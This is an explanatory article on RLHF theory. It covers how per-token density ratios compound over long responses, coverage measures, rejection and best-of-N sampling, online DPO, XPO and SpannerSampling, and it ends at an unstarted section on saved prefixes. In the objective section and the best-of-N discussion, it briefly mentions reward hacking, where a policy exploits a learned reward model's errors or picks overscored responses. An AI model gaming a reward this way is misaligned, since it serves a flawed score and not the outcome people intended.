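# How density ratios compound over long autoregressive responses, and when token-level structure helps

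## Density ratios, coverage and how they multiply over tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far, and a sampler draws one. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. Then, in post-training, they shift its probabilities towards responses that people or automatic checkers score highly. The density ratio measures this shift for a single response. It is the response's probability under one policy divided by its probability under another, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratio is also a product, with one factor per token. Over thousands of tokens, the ratio can become extremely large even when every factor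 is close to one.

If the ratio for a response is 1,000, the improved model would produce it a thousand times as often as the original model does, so finding it by sampling from the original takes about a thousand times as many draws. Theorists use *coverage* to mean how readily the original model already produces the responses that the improved model would give.

### The objective

In the usual formulation a prompt $x$ arrives, the model returns a response $y$ of $H$ tokens, and the response earns a reward $r(x,y)$ between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

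$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

with a further average over prompts. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's own responses. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. One reason to charge that price is that the reward often comes from a learned reward model, and a policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

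In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare two responses rather than score each one. The Bradley–Terry model relates these comparisons to rewards by setting the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ to $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is then preferred in about 73% of comparisons. The standard method, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) restates, is to fit a reward function to the comparisons and then maximize the objective above. In online RLHF, the learner keeps choosing new responses and collecting feedback on them during training.

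The objective has an explicit solution, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, write as

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The KL-regularized optimal policy is the reference policy with its high-reward responses scaled up, and its density ratio is at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ for responses of any length. This policy is the usual target in this literature, though some results use another, such as the distribution of correct answers.

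### Why the ratio is a product

By the chain rule of probability, which *Large Language Models* (2026) places at the heart of next-token prediction, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Dividing one such product by another gives

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}.$$

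Each factor on the right is a per-token ratio, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the same product outside language modeling, through molecular simulation, climate attribution and other fields that compare two step-by-step processes.

Per-token density ratios only slightly above 1 compound quickly over a long response. A ratio of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens gives $1.001^{10{,}000}$, or about 22,000, and a ratio of 1.01 gives about $10^{43}$. If the ratio is instead 2 at just 20 tokens and exactly 1 everywhere else, the product is $2^{20}$, or about a million, whether the response has 20 tokens or 20,000.

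Extra tokens therefore do harm only where the two policies differ, because a token on which they agree contributes a factor of 1. A 50,000-token proof that departs from the reference policy at five tokens, with a ratio of 2 at each, has a density ratio of 2^5 = 32, while a 40-token reply with a ratio of 2 at every token has a density ratio of 2^40, or about a trillion.

Per-token ratios can also fall below 1, since a policy that raises the probability of some tokens must lower that of others. The density ratio averages exactly 1 over responses from the reference policy. But on responses drawn from the target policy, the product of per-token ratios tends to grow as the response gets longer, because the expected log ratio at each position is a KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions, which is never negative.

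Measurements suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's next-token distribution at rather few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The team took the trained models' responses to competition mathematics problems and compared the base and trained models' next-token distributions after every prefix. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which holds the model closer to its starting point. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the base model's text progressively recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse swap, with a similarly small fraction, eliminated it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given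 answers, changed the distribution at far more positions.

When two distributions differ at only a small share of tokens, the exponent in the density ratio is smaller but doesn't disappear. Two percent of a 10,000-token response is 200 tokens, and a ratio of 1.1 at each of them multiplies to about 190 million. Small differences also add up where the distributions are nearly identical. An average log ratio of 0.001 over 8,300 tokens multiplies the density ratio by about 4,000.

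### Three measures of coverage

A density ratio compares two policies on a single response, but a theorem about the two policies requires one number that summarizes the ratios across responses. The literature has three common ways to get this number.

The sequence-level coverage coefficient is the largest density ratio that any response attains:

$$C_{\max} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

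The token-level coverage coefficient is the largest per-token ratio over all prefixes. Foster and colleagues note that it can be at most 2 even when the sequence-level coefficient is at least $2^H$.

The average ratio replaces the maximum with an expectation over the target's responses:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average ratio equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, another standard distance between distributions. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues show that if the per-token ratios are independent and identically distributed, the average ratio for $H$ tokens is the one-token average raised to the power $H$, so the average also compounds, but from a smaller base.

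Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the coverage profile, which keeps the whole tail of the distribution:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

This is the share of the target's responses that are at least $N$ times rarer under the reference policy. A small value is good.

A toy example with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, shows how much these measures can differ. The reference policy assigns each token probability 0.5 at every position, and the target assigns A probability 0.6 regardless of the preceding tokens. The per-token ratio is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

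| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.0 | 20 |
| $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, the geometric mean of the ratio under the target | 7.5 | $6\times10^{8}$ |
| Average ratio under the target | 50 | $10^{17}$ |
| Largest ratio | $8\times10^{7}$ | $10^{79}$ |
| Coverage profile at $N=1{,}000$ | 0.5% | 98% |

At 100 tokens the largest ratio is about 80 million, but it belongs to the response made up entirely of A's, which the target policy would produce about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. The largest ratio is too pessimistic because we can match the target closely without that response. The same can happen with the softmax policies that language models use. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the maximum ratio for these policies can be exponentially large while the average stays close to constant. But when the policies differ at every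 position, the gentler measures also become very large at longer lengths, as the right-hand column shows.

All three measures relate to KL divergence, which adds over tokens where ratios multiply. KL is the mean of the log ratio, the coverage profile describes its upper tail, and the sequence-level coefficient gives its maximum. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

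$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \log C_{\text{avg}} \;\le\; \log C_{\max},$$

which for the toy example at 100 tokens reads 2.0, 3.9 and 18.2. A KL divergence that grows in proportion to length therefore forces both coefficients to grow at least exponentially.

A small KL divergence from the reference policy does not guarantee a bounded density ratio, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes. For example, two policies could almost agree, except that one response has probability $10^{-6}$ under the target and $10^{-100}$ under the reference. That response adds only about 0.0002 to the KL divergence, but it makes the largest ratio $10^{94}$ and the average ratio about $10^{88}$. By contrast, the coverage profile stays at one in a million for every $N$ from 2 up to $10^{94}$. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that KL bounds the profile, with $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/(\log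 N - 1 + 1/N)$. They also give a pair of distributions that nearly attains this bound, but it can be very loose for other pairs. In the toy example, the bound allows up to 34% of responses to have a ratio above 1,000, but only 0.5% do.

### What coverage costs

Rejection sampling makes the link between density ratios and computation exact. The aim is to produce a response distributed according to the target policy, using only draws from the reference policy. Choose a number $M$ at least as large as the largest ratio. Draw $y$ from the reference policy, accept it with probability $\pi(y\mid x)/(M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, and otherwise draw again. The chance that a given draw ends in acceptance is

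$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{1}{M},$$

so the procedure takes $M$ draws on average. With a smaller $M$ it is cheaper, but the responses whose ratio exceeds $M$ come out too rarely. For the KL-regularized optimal policy there is an extra step, since its normalizing constant is unknown. The sampler that Foster and colleagues use first estimates the constant from $4M\log(4/\delta)$ reference draws and then runs through at most as many candidates again, where $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure. The cost is still about $M$, up to the logarithm.

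Best-of-N sampling is simpler and far more common. It draws $N$ responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure how much sampling it needs by response coverage, the expected number of generations until an optimal response appears, averaged over prompts. They write it $C_{\text{base}}$ for the base model. The chance that $N$ draws contain no optimal response is at most $C_{\text{base}}/N$, so about $C_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon$ draws reduce it to $\varepsilon$.

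Response coverage can be written as a density ratio. Let the target be the base model restricted to optimal responses. If the base model produces an optimal response with probability $p$, each optimal response is exactly $1/p$ times as likely under the target as under the base model, and $1/p$ is also the expected number of draws needed to get one. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, the density ratio to a target that always solves it is 1,000, and about 4,600 draws give a 99% chance of at least one success.

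For other targets, the coverage profile gives a tighter estimate of how many draws best-of-N needs. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-N with $N \ge 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ falls short of the target policy's expected reward by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$, provided $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half. In the toy example at 100 tokens, with $M=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 9,200 draws keep the shortfall below 0.015 for any reward between 0 and 1. An estimate based on the largest ratio would have been tens of millions of draws. Conversely, they prove that for every $N$ there is some reward function on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$.

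These counts assume that the score is correct. If the reward model is flawed, drawing more responses also raises the chance of picking one whose score is too high. Huang, Block and colleagues prove a guarantee for best-of-N with one error term that shrinks like $C_{\text{avg}}/N$ and another that grows like $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's root-mean-square error, so past some point extra sampling can make the answers worse.

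Good coverage in the base model can be lost during training, because the learner samples from a policy that keeps changing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt on which the base model samples the optimal response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, then drives that probability down until it is exponentially small in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy, even as the expected reward keeps rising. Recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this, but periodically resetting the reference policy to the latest policy does. The construction does not depend on response length, so bad coverage does not always come from compounding over tokens.

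### Counting scores and counting samples

Foster and colleagues measure how many responses learning takes with two counts: reward queries, the responses that receive a score, and sampling queries, the responses that the model generates. Best-of-N scores every response it draws, so its two counts are equal. Other algorithms generate a great many responses but score only those that differ enough from the ones already scored. Their reward queries can stay modest while their sampling queries grow with the density ratio, and the gap between the two can be exponential in response length. Which count matters more depends on the task. A human judgement or a long formal verification takes far more time or money than generating a short response. Sampling can also be counted in tokens, which only multiplies the count by $H$ for responses of $H$ tokens.

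An outcome reward is a single score for the finished response, such as whether a proof checks or which of two answers a user prefers. A process reward scores each token, step or prefix. RLHF systems mostly use outcome rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a typical implementation in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of the completion, while each token has a KL penalty of $\beta$ times its log ratio. The penalty can be split across tokens because the response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. It measures how far the policy moved from the reference policy at each token, but not how much each token contributed to the final score.

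If a response depends on 20 two-way choices and the base model gets each one right half the time, a learner that samples whole responses and sees only an outcome reward needs about a million samples on average to get one success. If a reliable process reward instead marks each choice as right or wrong, and the learner can return to the prefix just before a mistake, it needs an average of two tries per choice, or about 40 for the whole response. The density ratio between the base model and a model that always succeeds is $2^{20}$ in both cases.

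## Searching for one correct response with a score only at the end

Suppose a response has $H$ binary tokens and the reference policy picks each token by a fair coin flip, so each of the $2^H$ strings has probability $2^{-H}$. One string $s$, unknown to the learner, earns reward 1, and every other string earns 0. With $H=20$, this is the earlier problem of 20 two-way choices with only an outcome reward. The problem can be solved exactly, and in the solution the density ratio grows exponentially with length even though every per-token ratio stays below 2.

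### The regularized solution and its cap

The KL-regularized optimal policy multiplies the weight of $s$ by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the weight of every other string alone, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*_\beta(s)=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{2^H-1+e^{1/\beta}}.$$

The other strings share the remaining probability equally. Dividing by $2^{-H}$ gives the density ratio of the correct string,

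$$\frac{\pi^*_\beta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=1+\frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{2^H}.$$

Since $Z$ is at least 1, the ratio is at most $e^{1/\beta}$. The same reasoning works for any reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$. There $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, which lies between 1 and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, and so

$$e^{-R_{\max}/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}.$$

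In their work on imperfect reward models, Huang and colleagues use both sides of this inequality before any learning to discard every candidate policy that is further from the reference.

The cap holds at any length, but if $\beta$ stays fixed while $H$ grows, the regularized policy stops producing the correct string. To succeed half the time it needs $e^{1/\beta}=2^H-1$, or

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\ln(2^H-1)}\approx\frac{1}{H\ln 2}.$$

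Length therefore returns through $\beta$, which has to shrink in proportion to $1/H$.

| Length $H$ | Chance of $s$ at $\beta=0.1$ | Density ratio of $s$ at $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta$ for success half the time | Density ratio of $s$ at that $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 979 | 0.144 | 512 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 21,573 | 0.072 | 524,288 |
| 40 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 22,026 | 0.036 | $5.5\times10^{11}$ |
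| 100 | $2\times10^{-26}$ | 22,026 | 0.014 | $6.3\times10^{29}$ |

One half is a natural threshold because *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model gives one response a probability above 1/2, greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, will return that response. This holds because the next correct token is at least as likely as the whole correct response. In the string problem, greedy decoding would find $s$ at any $\beta$, since the optimal policy always makes the correct token slightly more likely. But at $\beta=0.1$ and $H=40$, the optimal policy gives the correct first token a probability of only about 0.50000001, and no learner could estimate so small a difference from a reasonable amount of data.

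KL regularization also connects a policy's value to its coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that any policy in their filtered class whose regularized reward is close to the optimum must also cover the optimal policy, as measured by the average density ratio. Their bound has a constant of order $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$. For the string problem with $H=20$ and $\beta=0.072$, it limits the average ratio between the optimal and uniform policies to about $8\times10^{11}$, while the true ratio is about 262,000. The bound becomes informative only when the learner is already extremely close to the optimum.

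### Every per-token ratio is below 2

Suppose the first $h$ tokens agree with $s$. Counting the strings that remain possible gives the optimal policy's probability for the next correct token:

$$\frac{2^{H-h-1}-1+e^{1/\beta}}{2^{H-h}-1+e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $H=20$ and $\beta=0.072$, the optimal policy gives the correct first token a probability of 75%. As long as every earlier token is correct, this probability rises to 83%, 90%, 94% and so on towards 100%. The reference policy gives each token 50%, so the per-token ratios are 1.5, 1.67, 1.8, 1.89 and so on, always below 2. After a wrong token, no continuation can receive a reward, so the optimal policy also gives each token 50% and the ratio is exactly 1. The token-level coverage coefficient is therefore below 2, but the 20 ratios along the correct string multiply to 524,288.

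Under the outcome reward, a string that matches $s$ in 19 of 20 positions scores 0, the same as a string that matches in none, so a learner cannot use the small ratios at each token to find $s$ one token at a time. Each failed guess rules out only one string. On average, a learner that never repeats a guess needs $(2^H+1)/2$ guesses, or about $2^{H-1}$, and a learner that draws independently from the reference policy needs $2^H$.

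Choosing guesses adaptively does not help, because every score is zero until the first success. The guesses are therefore equivalent to a list fixed in advance, and a list of $T$ different strings contains $s$ with probability $T/2^H$. For 20 tokens, the chance that 10,000 guesses include $s$ is less than 1%. Comparisons are even less informative than scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person shown two wrong strings chooses at random, and a person shown $s$ and a wrong string picks $s$ only 73% of the time, so the learner would have to repeat a comparison several times to recognize $s$.

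A small token-level coefficient is therefore not enough. The amount of sampling required by an algorithm from Foster and colleagues depends on this coefficient, but the algorithm also needs reset access and an optimal policy with a simple form at every token.

A uniform reference policy is an extreme choice. If the base model gave each correct token a probability of 0.9, it would produce a particular 20-token string about once in 8 draws, and a $\beta$ of about 0.5 would be small enough for success half the time. At the same per-token probability, it would produce a particular 200-token string about once in 1.4 billion draws. Pre-training slows the growth in the number of draws needed, but that growth is still exponential in length unless the per-token probabilities approach 1 as responses get longer.

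### Why online DPO needs good coverage

In the string problem, any learner needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the string. Many problems with equally bad coverage are much easier, but whether a learner can exploit this depends on how it explores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It relies on a rearrangement of the optimal policy's formula:

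$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The difference between their rewards is then $\beta$ times the difference between their log ratios. DPO adjusts the policy until these differences predict which response people preferred. In each round, online DPO fits the policy to all comparisons so far, samples two responses from it, gets a label for which is better, and adds the labeled pair to the data. It explores passively, since it tries new responses only when the current policy happens to produce them.

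*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can be very slow even with only two possible responses. The better one has reward 1 and the worse one 1/2, and the reference policy gives the better one probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. The learner chooses between two policies, the reference and the optimal one. As long as both samples in every round are the worse response, the learner is comparing a response with itself, so its loss is the same for both policies and it may stay with the reference. With constant probability this continues for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, and in each of them the learner's policy falls short of the best regularized reward by at least 1/8. At $\beta=0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds.

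Length plays no part in this construction, because each response is a single token. Foster and colleagues state the general consequence as a lower bound on the number of reward queries. Up to constants, online DPO needs

$$T_{\text{data}}\;\gtrsim\;\min\left\{C_{\max},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the sequence-level coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. This holds even when a handful of parameters describes every policy in the class. Because of the cap, $C_{\max}$ is never the larger of the two terms. Good coverage is also sufficient in the linear setting described below, where online DPO needs a number of queries polynomial in $C_{\max}$ and the other parameters.

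### Optimism and coverability

The two-response example depends on a tie. The data favor neither policy, and a learner that broke the tie towards the untried response would find it almost at once. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, breaks such ties systematically. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a comparison, and chooses the next policy by minimizing

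$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

The second sum is the usual DPO loss over preferred responses $y_+$ and rejected ones $y_-$. The first sum runs over the responses $\tilde y_i$ sampled from the reference policy, and it is smaller for policies that give those responses less probability. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore selects those that move away from the reference policy's usual responses. Reinforcement learning theorists call this optimism because the learner acts as if untested options were good, and either earns a high reward or learns that they are not. In the two-response example, any $\alpha>0$ makes XPO switch to the optimal policy after one round of uninformative data.

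XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference policy with *coverability*, a property of the whole class $\Pi$ of policies that the learner considers:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{y}\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Here $\mu$ can be any distribution over responses, even one that no one can sample from. Coverability is small if a single distribution covers every policy in the class well. XPO finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularized reward after about $C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which comparisons between responses of very different quality nearly always come out the same way and so give little information about the size of the difference. The bound has no term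 of the form $e^{1/\beta}$. The theorem assumes realizability, and it bounds the density ratios of all policies in the class.

For a single prompt, the best $\mu$ weights each response in proportion to the highest probability any policy in the class assigns it, and coverability is the sum of those highest probabilities. A class of two policies therefore has coverability of at most 2, however poor the reference policy is. In the string problem, the learner must allow for every possible $s$, so its class has $2^H$ policies, each with probability 1/2 on its own string, and coverability is $2^{H-1}$. XPO's guarantee is then no better than guessing, which is unavoidable in this problem.

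Between these extremes lie linear softmax policies,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, or features, that describes the response, and $\theta$ gives a weight to each. If the reward is itself a weighted sum of the features, the optimal policy belongs to this class. XPO then needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. One factor of $d$ measures how often data on old responses can mislead the learner about new ones, and the other is the logarithm of the effective number of policies. Neither depends on the number of possible responses.

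Xie and colleagues also tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of training, comparing it with the same procedure without the exploration term. XPO scored 29.4 against 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 against 24.9 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift such scores by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain. Their implementation also departs from the theory by drawing both responses from the current policy, and it turns off the exploration term in the third round. The experiment suggests that the exploration term does no harm, but it is weak evidence for the exponential advantage in the theorem.

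### Sampling still costs as much as coverage

XPO generates only two responses per round, but coverage still matters when it chooses the next policy. The normalizing constants cancel in the DPO loss but not in the exploration term, where $\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y)$ contains the logarithm of a sum over all possible responses. A learner that can only draw samples cannot estimate this sum well if the responses that contribute most to it are very rare.

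Foster and colleagues prove that, in their framework, some such cost is unavoidable. Their learner may sample from any linear softmax policy it can name, not just from the base model, but it sees the features of a response only after drawing it. The hard problem has one prompt. The base model nearly always gives a worthless null response, and with a small probability $q$ it gives a hidden response $y^*$, the only one that earns a reward. A large number of other responses exist that the base model never gives. The features of $y^*$ form a random unit vector $\theta^*$ in $d$ dimensions, and the features of everything else are zero. The learner has three ways to find $y^*$:

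- It can submit arbitrary responses for scoring, which takes a number of reward queries proportional to the number $|\mathcal Y|$ of possible responses.
- It can sample from the base model until $y^*$ appears, which takes about $1/q$ draws.
- It can guess a parameter $\theta$ close to $\theta^*$, because the policy with that parameter would produce $y^*$ often. But a random direction has an overlap greater than $\beta$ with $\theta^*$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta^2d/2}$.

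Theorem 2.1 of the paper makes this precise. An algorithm that works on all problems with rewards between 0 and 1 and coverage up to $C^*$ must use either at least $|\mathcal Y|/8$ reward queries or a number of samples

$$T_{\text{comp}}\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C^*\right\}\right).$$

When $d\ge\beta^{-3}$, the first term is at least as large as the second, and the bound reduces to the smaller of coverage and an exponential in $1/\beta$.

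In the string problem, setting $\beta=1/(2H\ln2)$, half the value at which the optimal policy succeeds half the time, makes the optimal policy output $s$ almost always and makes $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ exactly $2^H$. For the sampling bound to reach $2^H$, the number of features $d$ must be about $(2H\ln2)^3$, which is 21,000 for 20 tokens and 2.7 million for 100. So $d^2$, the main factor in XPO's number of reward queries, grows only like the sixth power of length, while the sampling bound grows like $2^H$. Ignoring constants and $\varepsilon$, $d^2$ is larger than $2^H$ until about 33 tokens, but at 100 tokens $d^2$ is $7\times10^{12}$ and $2^H$ is $10^{30}$.

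Foster and colleagues hide the features of unsampled responses to rule out algorithms that search the entire response space. In practice, though, a developer can run any text through a network and read off its features, even if the model never produced it. Foster and colleagues also acknowledge that a learner with access to exact log probabilities might learn more, which would make a lower bound harder to prove. Huang and colleagues have a related theorem that covers part of this case. They study self-improvement, where the target is the base model's own most likely response, and let the learner see the exact probability of every response it draws. The number of samples must still grow roughly in proportion to coverage, although this result is for a learner that can sample only from the base model.

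### SpannerSampling

If coverage sets a lower bound on the number of samples, an algorithm can at best keep the number of scores from depending on coverage. SpannerSampling, also by Foster and colleagues, achieves this for linear softmax policies. It draws only from the base model and works in two phases.

The first phase collects a small set of informative pairs, which the paper calls a spanner. For each prompt the algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the base model and computes the difference between the two feature vectors in each pair. It keeps a matrix

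$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum\varphi\varphi^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the differences $\varphi$ of all pairs selected so far and $\lambda I$ is a small starting value. The quantity $\sqrt{\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi}$ measures how unfamiliar a new difference is. Only when it exceeds a threshold $\nu$ does the algorithm send the pair for scoring and add it to the matrix. With one feature and differences of length 1, the unfamiliarity after $n$ selected pairs is about $1/\sqrt n$, so selection stops after about $1/\nu^2$ pairs. With $d$ features it stops after roughly $d/\nu^2$, up to a logarithm, no matter how many pairs the algorithm draws. It can therefore generate enough responses to see the rare good ones without paying for more scores.

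The second phase improves the reward estimate in rounds:

1. Fit $\theta$ by least squares to all the score differences collected so far.
2. For a new prompt, draw a comparison response $y'$ from the base model.
3. Estimate how much better each candidate $y$ is than $y'$, but set the estimate to zero when the pair is unfamiliar by the measure above.
4. Draw a response from the base model reweighted by the exponential of this truncated estimate divided by $\beta$, using rejection sampling.
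5. Score both responses and add them to the data.

At the end the algorithm returns one of the policies from these rounds, chosen at random.

Truncation in step 3 limits how many draws the rejection sampler needs. An early estimate of $\theta$ can be badly wrong in directions the data have not covered, and may predict enormous rewards there. The resulting policy could then have a far larger density ratio than the optimal policy. With truncation, the ratio stays within a constant factor of $C_{\max}$ for most prompts and comparison responses, so each sample takes about $C_{\max}$ draws from the base model.

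For accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the two costs are, up to logarithms,

$$T_{\text{data}}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta}\right)\frac{d^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},\qquad T_{\text{comp}}=\tilde O\!\left(C_{\max}\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\right)T_{\text{data}}^2.$$

The number of reward queries does not depend on coverage. For small $\varepsilon$, it grows like $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for XPO. For a response of $H$ tokens with $d$ separate features at each position, $d^2$ becomes $d^2H^2$, and the amount of sampling grows by another factor of $H$ if it is counted in tokens rather than whole responses. If $\beta$ shrinks like $1/H$, as in the string problem, the number of reward queries still grows only polynomially with length, provided the features exist. But the amount of sampling depends on $C_{\max}$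 and can grow exponentially.

SpannerSampling also needs exponentially many draws after training. It returns a procedure that reweights the base model's samples, so every response a user requests takes about $C_{\max}$ draws. A developer might prefer an ordinary trained policy that explores by sampling from itself, as online DPO and XPO do. But Foster and colleagues show that no algorithm restricted to exploring with policies from the linear softmax class can guarantee both a polynomial number of reward queries and a running time polynomial in $d$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. It encodes a logic formula in the features so that a policy nearly always gives a null response unless its parameters satisfy a large share of the formula's clauses,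 and such parameters are hard to find. The result applies to any exploration bonus if the learner explores by sampling from the policies it trains. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because truncation takes its policies outside the linear softmax class.

### What linear features assume

With a linear reward, scoring one response helps to estimate the weights of its features, which other responses may share. After enough scores, the learner can predict rewards for responses it has never seen. This does not help when the only correct response is an unknown string. To represent every possible answer with one feature map, the learner needs a $\theta_s$ for each string $s$ such that $\langle\theta_s,\phi(y)\rangle$ is 1 for $y=s$ and 0 otherwise. In a table with a row for each $s$ and a column for each $y$, these values form an identity matrix of size $2^H$, which requires $2^H$ features. (Allowing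 each row an arbitrary constant shift, which would not change the policy, saves at most one feature.) With $d\approx2^H$, a bound of order $d^2$ is of order $4^H$, which is worse than trying all $2^H$ strings.

A small change to the reward removes the problem. Suppose the score is still given only at the end, but is now the fraction of tokens that match $s$. This score is linear in about $H$ features, one for each token. For a 20-token string, the learner can submit all zeros and then 20 more strings, each with a different token flipped to one. Each flip raises the score by 1/20 if that token of $s$ is one and lowers it by 1/20 if it is zero, so 21 scores identify $s$ exactly.

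The density ratio has not improved, because $s$ still has probability $2^{-20}$ under the coin-flipping reference. A regularized policy for this reward that outputs $s$ half the time must still make it 524,288 times as likely as the reference does. The learner avoids having to draw many samples because it knows every string's features in advance and can work out which strings to submit. The learner in Foster and colleagues' lower bound may also submit any response for scoring, but it sees a response's features only after sampling that response.

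Language-model training usually falls between these two rewards. A proof checker rejects a proof with one wrong step just as it rejects a page of nonsense, so its verdict resembles the reward for the unknown string. But a pre-trained network may have internal features that predict which proofs will pass. The linear softmax class includes language models in which every layer but the last is frozen, and Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning full networks behaves similarly. They consider extending their algorithms to general nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

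## Exploring from saved prefixes, one token at a time

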